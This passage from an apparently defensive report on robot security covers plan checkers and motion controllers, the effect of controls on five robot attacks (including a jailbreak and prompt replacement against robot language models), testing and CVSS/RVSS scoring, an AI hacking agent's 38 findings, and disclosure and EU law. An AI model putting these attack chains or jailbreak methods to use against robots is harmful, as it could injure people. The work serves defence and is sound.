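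The objection still applies if the attacker can reach the checker's own prompt. Ravichandran and colleagues show that a designer can easily change RoboGuard's rules. For a simulated disaster-response robot, they dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. An intruder with write access to the rules could drop the one against harming people. The attackers in their tests could at most read the checker's rules and map, so the 5.2% figure doesn't measure how well RoboGuard resists an attacker who can change them.

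The map needs the same protection. In one test on the real robot, RoboGuard let the Jackal explore freely until it found a person, and only then added a constraint against colliding with them. An intruder who deleted the person from the map would remove the constraint too. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard depends on an accurate map and that protecting the robot's perception requires separate safeguards.

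A maker should therefore store the checker's rules with the signed firmware, where neither the settings page nor any function the model can call can change them. The checker should receive its map in authenticated messages from the perception software. If an operator needs different rules for different jobs, the maker can supply several approved sets and require someone at the robot to select one.

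### Limits that the model and the app cannot change

Even an honest checker with a correct map works too slowly to prevent every collision. It approves a move, and then someone steps into the robot's path. The distance a robot needs to stop is

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before it starts to brake, and *a* is how hard it brakes. At 1 metre per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 0.25 metres. A motion controller that reacts in 0.05 seconds adds 5 centimetres. A language model that takes 6.6 seconds to respond, as in the Western Australian simulation, would add 6.6 metres.

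Speed limits and obstacle stops therefore belong in a controller between the main computer and the motors. One suitable method is a control barrier function, which Ravichandran and colleagues list among the traditional tools of robot safety. In a simple version, the robot may approach an obstacle only at a speed that falls as it gets closer:

approach speed ≤ *k*(*d* − *d*₀)

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *d*₀ is the smallest distance allowed, and *k* sets how sharply the robot slows. If *k* is 1 per second and *d*₀ is 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. At 0.5 metres it may not come any closer. The controller applies the limit to every command, whether it came from the owner, a jailbroken model or an intruder.

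The controller should have its own processor, which an intruder with root access to the main computer cannot reach. The main computer and the app should be able to request movements but not change the limits or replace the controller's software. In the Go2 audit, Huang and colleagues similarly recommend separating the parts that control dangerous movement from those that deal with users. An owner who needs a higher limit, for example on an empty test track, can turn a key on the robot.

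The emergency stop should be a physical button connected directly to this controller or to the motors' power supply, so that it works even when the main computer has frozen or been taken over by an intruder. On a legged robot, the controller should lower the body before cutting the power so that the robot doesn't fall. The controller should also stop the robot when new commands stop arriving. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that without this fail-safe, an attacker who jams the radio link may leave the robot carrying out its last command indefinitely.

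A motion controller checks a movement's speed and distance but not its purpose. It would let a robot film a bedroom, wait in front of a fire exit or pour detergent into the coffee maker, so it can't replace a plan checker. In their Sydney survey, Huang and colleagues describe existing defences as fragmented, with gaps between formal safety rules and motion control. An attacker can also keep the robot from moving by making the controller detect an obstacle that isn't there. The extra hardware is hardly worth its cost on a desk robot that only turns its head, but a walking machine heavy enough to injure someone should have it.

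### Five attacks against the controls

The table shows how these controls would have affected five attacks. "Stops" means the control would have broken the attack as the researchers carried it out. "Limits" means the attacker would have had fewer opportunities or could have done less damage.

| Control | Go2 jailbreak | Reachy Mini prompt replacement | UniPwn | UniBLEed | CVE-2026-27509 on the Go2 |
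|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate device key and fresh challenge | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| Ownership check in the cloud | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect |
| Signed firmware with secure boot | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Services closed by default | No effect | Stops | Limits | Limits | Stops |
| Authenticated DDS messages | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops |
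| Function list with limits in code | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Plan checker with protected rules | Stops most attempts | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Separate motion controller | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Most of these entries are inferences from how the attacks worked, because nobody has repeated all five attacks with each control in place. Real repairs support two of them. Paganini reports that Unitree's ownership check closed the cloud route that UniBLEed used. Hiding the relevant DDS topics blocked CVE-2026-27509 on ordinary Go2 firmware. The plan checker entry relies on RoboGuard's results with similar harmful tasks on a different robot.

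Three of the attacks share an official category, "missing authentication for critical function". Akingbola and colleagues assign it to the Reachy Mini's settings page, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) to UniBLEed, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) to the Go2's message flaw. The check was missing from a web page in the first case, a Bluetooth service in the second and an internal message service in the third. Adding a login to the web pages would have stopped only the first attack.

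One control missing from the table is a button on the robot that opens Bluetooth setup. It would have restricted both UniPwn and UniBLEed to the few minutes when an owner was changing the Wi-Fi settings.

Signed firmware would not have prevented any of the five break-ins, but it would keep an intruder with root access from permanently replacing the robot's system software. It would not necessarily remove the program planted through CVE-2026-27509, because the Go2 stored it as one of the owner's programs, not as firmware. To remove that program, the owner would also need a factory reset that erases stored programs.

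## Testing, scoring and repairing robot vulnerabilities

A robot can have all the right security controls in its design and still ship with a port that a developer forgot to close. Testers have to attack the finished robot to find such mistakes, preferably before it goes on sale.

### How an assessment proceeds

Testers first establish which systems they are allowed to test. Buying a robot does not give anyone the right to probe the maker's servers, which hold other customers' data, so an outside team needs the maker's permission to test them. Akingbola and colleagues tested only their own hardware on private networks. Open Robotics promises in *REP 2006*, the disclosure policy for ROS, not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith. The promise doesn't cover tests on a working robot without its owner's consent, because someone could get hurt.

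Testers should next list every way into the robot. The Derby team searched the network for devices, then tried all 65,535 TCP ports on the PC that ran the Reachy Mini and found the settings page. They read the source code afterwards to learn why the page let strangers in. Scanning first is a good habit because it shows what is open in practice, whatever the designers intended. Testers should repeat the scan with each optional feature switched on, since a scan of the Reachy Mini's default set-up would have missed the settings page. The list should also include the robot's Bluetooth services, its USB and debug ports, and every cloud address it contacts.

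Testers then work through the parts.

| Part | What to try | Where to try it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Search it for stored keys, offer it false certificates, send commands from another app | A spare phone, with the robot's motors off |
| Radio | Connect without pairing, replay an old setup message, send overlong values | Out of range of other people's robots |
| Cloud | Use one test account to reach a robot that belongs to another | The maker's test servers, or two robots the testers own |
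| Language model | Make harmful requests in every language it understands, and place instructions in signs and documents | A dummy robot API that records calls without moving anything |
| Motion | Send out-of-range commands, cut the connection, press the emergency stop while the main computer is frozen | Simulation, then a restrained robot |

The model needs more repetition than the other parts, because it may refuse a request ten times and obey it the eleventh. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is

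(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers need to see an attack fail 299 times in a row to be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. After only 11 straight failures, the success rate could still be as high as 24% at the same confidence level. The result applies only to that attack on that version of the model. If the robot's maker switches to a newer cloud model, the testers have to start again, even though nothing on the robot has changed.

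Tests that move a robot can injure people. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, was in Germany when he took control of a Yarbo robot lawnmower in the United States and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge, according to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). The demonstration showed that a stranger could steer the mower, but testing this does not require blades or a person in the mower's path.

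Simulation is the safest place to start. The security company VicOne (2026) released a free extension for Nvidia's robot simulator that lets developers add attack scenarios and check whether their robot strays from its task or its permitted area. According to The Robot Report, the extension grew out of a hacking exercise at the DEF CON conference in August, which covered AI models, perception, cloud services and robot communications. A simulator reproduces only what its developers put into it, so it won't include a mistake in the real motion controller's firmware. The final tests therefore need the real machine. A legged robot should hang from a frame with its feet off the floor, a wheeled one should sit on blocks, and an exoskeleton should be on a stand with nobody inside it. One person should stand by with a power switch that does not depend on the software under test.

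### Thirty-eight flaws in three robots

The largest recent assessment of this sort combined human testers with an AI agent. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics and IOActive, along with two outside researchers, published a study of a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. They gave CAI, Alias's open-source hacking agent, each product's name but no documentation. The agent looked for interfaces, tested them and wrote attacks, while people guided it and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud.

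They reported 38 flaws and scored the severity themselves. IOActive counts 16 as critical, 14 as high, 6 as medium and 2 as low.

| Robot | Flaws | Most serious result | Not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Root access, then a route to 267 mowers | Moving another owner's mower |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth commands accepted without authentication | A suspected fault that might reverse a motor setting |
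| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Movement commands and firmware data accepted without authentication | Switching off the suction on a window |

The lawnmower shows how one robot can expose many:

1. A debugging service, meant for developers, was open to the local network and gave root access without a login.
2. A file on the mower contained the login for the maker's message server, and every mower used the same one.
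3. That server still had its factory administrator password. Using it, the agent listed 267 connected mowers, and the team confirmed that it could send commands to any of them.

Hookii could have interrupted this chain at any step by removing the debugging service before sale, giving each mower a login that worked only for its own messages, or changing the server's password. The 267 mowers were only those connected when the agent looked, so the whole fleet may be larger.

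The server's records showed that an outside client had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not identify the client, which could have been an intruder, another researcher or a contractor. The mower also has its own mobile-phone connection, so putting it on a separate Wi-Fi network, as owners are usually advised to do, would not have cut it off from the maker's servers.

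On the exoskeleton, the team inferred each device's identifier from its Bluetooth address and used it to retrieve the owner's email address and usage history from the cloud. The ownership check was again missing, and the predictable identifier made this flaw easier to exploit. The team found two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws only by reading the app's code, and nobody has shown that those two can be exploited.

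### Whether AI has made expertise unnecessary

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues draw a large conclusion from these results. Their abstract puts the work at months of specialised research before AI, and says that anyone with a modern AI tool can now automate it. The paper's own figures are more modest. The agent took about 7 hours in total, against an estimated 33 hours for experts:

33 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.7

A nearly fivefold saving is useful, but it amounts to days, not months. The reported times are also approximate, not controlled measurements. These robots were easy targets for anyone who knew how to look for vulnerabilities, and the only comparison with actual people weakens the claim further. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours.

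The study doesn't test whether a beginner could have gotten the same results. Its authors include Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, who had recently broken into the Go2, and Lucas Apa, who has been hacking robots since at least 2017. Researchers with that experience know which leads to follow and when a test is about to become dangerous. A fair test would compare what beginners with the agent, beginners without it, and experts each found on the same robots.

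Alias Robotics and IOActive also have products or services to sell. An EU grant supports Alias Robotics' defence product, which the paper says must evolve to meet AI attacks. IOActive's article, which is based on the paper, ends by offering assessments. The article also claims more than the paper does, saying that all 177 of the exoskeleton's Bluetooth commands would run without authentication from up to 70 metres away. In the paper, 177 is the number of commands the team found by decompiling the app, and the 70-metre range comes from the datasheet for the window cleaner's Bluetooth module.

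None of this casts much doubt on the flaws themselves, because an open debugging port is easy to confirm whatever the authors' commercial interest. Other evidence supports a narrower version of their claim. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given software code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known logic errors, along with serious new ones. Those tests were on ordinary software rather than robots, but such software makes up much of a robot. Makers should assume that people with little training can find a missing login, and should run an agent like CAI on each release. They will still need an expert to judge how a flaw could hurt someone nearby.

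### Working out a CVSS score

After finding a flaw, testers usually rate it with CVSS. The score helps a maker decide what to repair first and helps owners decide how quickly to install an update. In version 3.1, an analyst rates eight properties of the flaw. These are Akingbola and colleagues' ratings for the Reachy Mini's open settings page, with the number that CVSS assigns to each:

| Property | Rating | Value |
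|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where the attacker must be | Adjacent network | 0.62 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope: whether the harm reaches a separately protected system | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality: loss of secret data | None | 0 |
| Integrity: unauthorised changes | High | 0.56 |
| Availability: loss of service | None | 0 |

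The last three values, *C*, *I* and *A*, give the impact:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The first four give the exploitability, which is a measure of how easy the attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The sum is 6.43. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.5, or medium.

The team's second finding, that a malicious web page could save a new personality but not apply it, also scored 6.5. This attacker can be anywhere on the internet, which raises the attack vector value from 0.62 to 0.85, but needs someone to open the page, which lowers the user interaction value from 0.85 to 0.62. The formula multiplies the two values, so swapping them doesn't change the score. The equal scores don't reflect that the first attack changes the robot's behaviour at once, while the second only leaves unused text on a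 disk.

The calculation doesn't include bodily harm. Its three impact ratings cover data and services, and no rating covers the robot's weight, its speed or the people around it. A humanoid heavy enough to break a child's arm would also score 6.5 if it had the same open settings page and an analyst gave it the same eight ratings. Rating availability as high would raise the score to 8.1, but that rating would mean the robot had stopped working, not that it had hurt someone. The newer CVSS 4.0 lets analysts record effects on human safety, but the base score doesn't include them.

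### A score that counts injury

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to fill this gap. It extends CVSS 3.0, whose weights and formulas give the same result for the Reachy Mini. The main addition is a safety value, *H*, in the impact formula:

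impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*) + 1.2*H*]

*H* is 0 if the flaw has no physical consequences, 0.15 if it could damage the surroundings and 0.35 if it could hurt a person. With *H* at 0, a newly reported flaw in the Reachy Mini's settings page keeps its 6.5. On the humanoid, the impact becomes

6.42 × (0.56 + 1.2 × 0.35) ≈ 6.29

Adding the exploitability score of 2.84 gives 9.13, which rounds up to 9.2. The same missing login goes from medium to critical because of the machine it exposes.

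RVSS also weights physical access differently. CVSS gives a low weight of 0.2 to attacks that require touching the machine, on the assumption that a computer sits in a locked room. RVSS raises this to 0.62 for a robot in a public place, such as an airport, and keeps 0.2 for one in an isolated industrial cell. The higher weight suits a hotel robot with a USB port at hand height.

RVSS can lower a score as well as raise it. The score for a missing authorisation check in small educational robots from Robotis drops from 9.1 to 7.7, mainly because an attacker would need to get close to them. A fault in ROS 2 that kept a program from exiting scores 0 under CVSS and 5.9 under RVSS. The higher figure assumes the worst case, injury to a person, although the software might run on anything from a toy to a forklift. Two analysts could easily disagree about that assumption, and assigning it a value of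 0.35 instead of 0 changes a score by as much as 2.7 points.

RVSS's treatment of age is harder to defend. It multiplies exploitability by 1.0 in the first month after a report and by up to 1.5 once the report is more than three years old, to penalise makers who leave flaws open. But a flaw doesn't become easier to exploit just because the report is old, so the exploitability score partly reflects the maker's conduct rather than the flaw itself.

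RVSS has not replaced CVSS even for its developers, Alias Robotics and IOActive, who used CVSS 3.1 to rate the 38 flaws in their 2026 study. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) supports RVSS with a comparison on flaws from real robots, but this support isn't independent because Mayoral-Vilches also co-wrote the book. For now, the most practical approach is to publish the CVSS score with a written description of the worst physical effect that testers demonstrated and the worst they think possible.

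### What a database of robot flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
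| All records: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot records: open to attack over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |

The 229 records not counted in the first two rows presumably require what CVSS calls local access, for example through an account on the machine or a malicious file that someone opens.

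The figure of 167 is strong evidence about the kind of mistake researchers keep finding, and it suggests that a maker with a small security budget should spend it on authentication first. It doesn't show that two-thirds of robots are open to strangers, because the database counts flaws rather than robots. A product with ten published flaws appears ten times, and one in which testers found no flaws doesn't appear at all.

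Researchers tend to buy robots that they can afford and that will interest an audience, which may be why so much published work concerns Unitree. Network attacks also make better presentations than attacks that require opening the robot, so the figure of 8 probably understates how many robots have weak debug ports.

The other 128 flaws have no confirmed fix, but makers may have repaired some of them without anyone outside confirming it. Still, the same analysis found confirmed fixes for 90% of the flaws in AI software. Poor record-keeping could explain part of the gap between robots and AI software, but probably not all of it, since a robot maker has to get new firmware onto machines in people's homes.

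The description of the community's DEF CON event on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as the organisers. VicOne sells robot security and so benefits if robots look insecure. Because the database is open, outsiders can check its counts. They should look most closely at the judgements about physical danger.

Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes an earlier public list, to which anyone could contribute. However, none of the 38 flaws from Alias's own study has a CVE number, because the team chose not to apply for any. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the CVE system is overloaded and mainly gives researchers credentials. They have a point about the overload, since the US National Vulnerability Database left over 93% of new records unanalysed for months in 2024. But owners can also use CVE records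 to check whether a robot is affected, which matters most when the maker won't discuss the flaws.

### How makers respond to reports

When the team tried to report the 12 flaws in Hypershell's exoskeleton, the company replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Researchers who get such a reply must either stay silent, which leaves owners unaware of the flaws, or publish before a fix exists.

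Unitree has done more to encourage vulnerability reports since UniPwn. It opened its reporting programme and, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., paid Laflamme $6,700 in bounties (rewards for reporting flaws privately) for UniBLEed. That is little for about three months' work, so bounties on this scale will mostly attract people who would have looked for flaws anyway. Still, by paying, Unitree has shown other researchers that it wants to hear from them.

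Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see Hypershell's reply as part of a pattern among East Asian manufacturers. Unitree's recent conduct is a counterexample, and the American maker of the Vision 60 and the French maker of the Reachy Mini have been no more forthcoming in public. According to IOActive, four of the six makers it contacted in 2017 replied, two of them promised repairs they never made, and one flaw took over a year to fix. A manufacturer's experience with outside researchers probably explains its response better than its location does.

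Alias's database set a deadline of 90 days, after which the finder of a flaw may publish it. A deadline keeps makers from stalling indefinitely, but robots can take longer to fix than websites. For the flaw in the Go2's block programs, 90 days would have ended on 1 February 2026, about three weeks before Unitree's fix. Laflamme and Peng waited, so the attack did not become public while owners had no repair. UniPwn's finders published without a fix after 129 days, which was reasonable because the company had stopped responding. A fixed deadline with an extension for makers who are visibly working on a repair handles both cases.

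Repairs also need testing. The maker should first reproduce the reported attack, then find the underlying mistake and search for it elsewhere in the product. Unitree's first repair for the Go2 closed one route to the program runner but left another open through the phone app. A second team should try variations of the original attack on the repaired version of every edition the company sells. The public notice should list the affected versions, the fixed version and anything owners must do. For a cloud repair, it should give the date because there is no version number.

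### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union is making some of this compulsory. The table gives the dates in the laws as adopted, which later amendments may have changed.

| EU rule | Applies from | Main security duty for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment rules (Delegated Regulation 2022/30) | 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected radio equipment must protect networks and personal data |
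| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Tampering and foreseeable attacks must not make a machine dangerous |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Makers must design products securely, repair flaws and accept reports |

The radio equipment rules already cover most consumer robots, because a robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is radio equipment. The rules took effect before Unitree repaired several of the flaws in its Go2 and G1, but national authorities decide whether a particular flaw violates the rules.

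The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is also in force, and it covers products that were on sale before it began. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A researcher's demonstration alone does not trigger this duty, so UniBLEed would probably not have required a report unless someone had also used it maliciously.

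The Act's main duties, which take effect in a year, would change more. Makers will have to publish a disclosure policy, give researchers a contact address and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. Hypershell would have to change its present policy to sell new exoskeletons in the EU. Products made solely for defence are exempt, so the Act may not cover a purely military version of the Vision 60.

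The Machinery Regulation comes closest to covering what CVSS 3.1 leaves out, because it treats a cyberattack as a possible cause of injury. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and machines to keep evidence of changes to safety-related software. The regulation would normally cover a warehouse humanoid but probably not a robot vacuum, since it excludes household appliances that the radio equipment or low-voltage rules already cover.

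China has a standard specifically for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025, which VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes as a security baseline. GB/T marks a recommended national standard, so makers need not follow it unless a contract or another regulation requires it.
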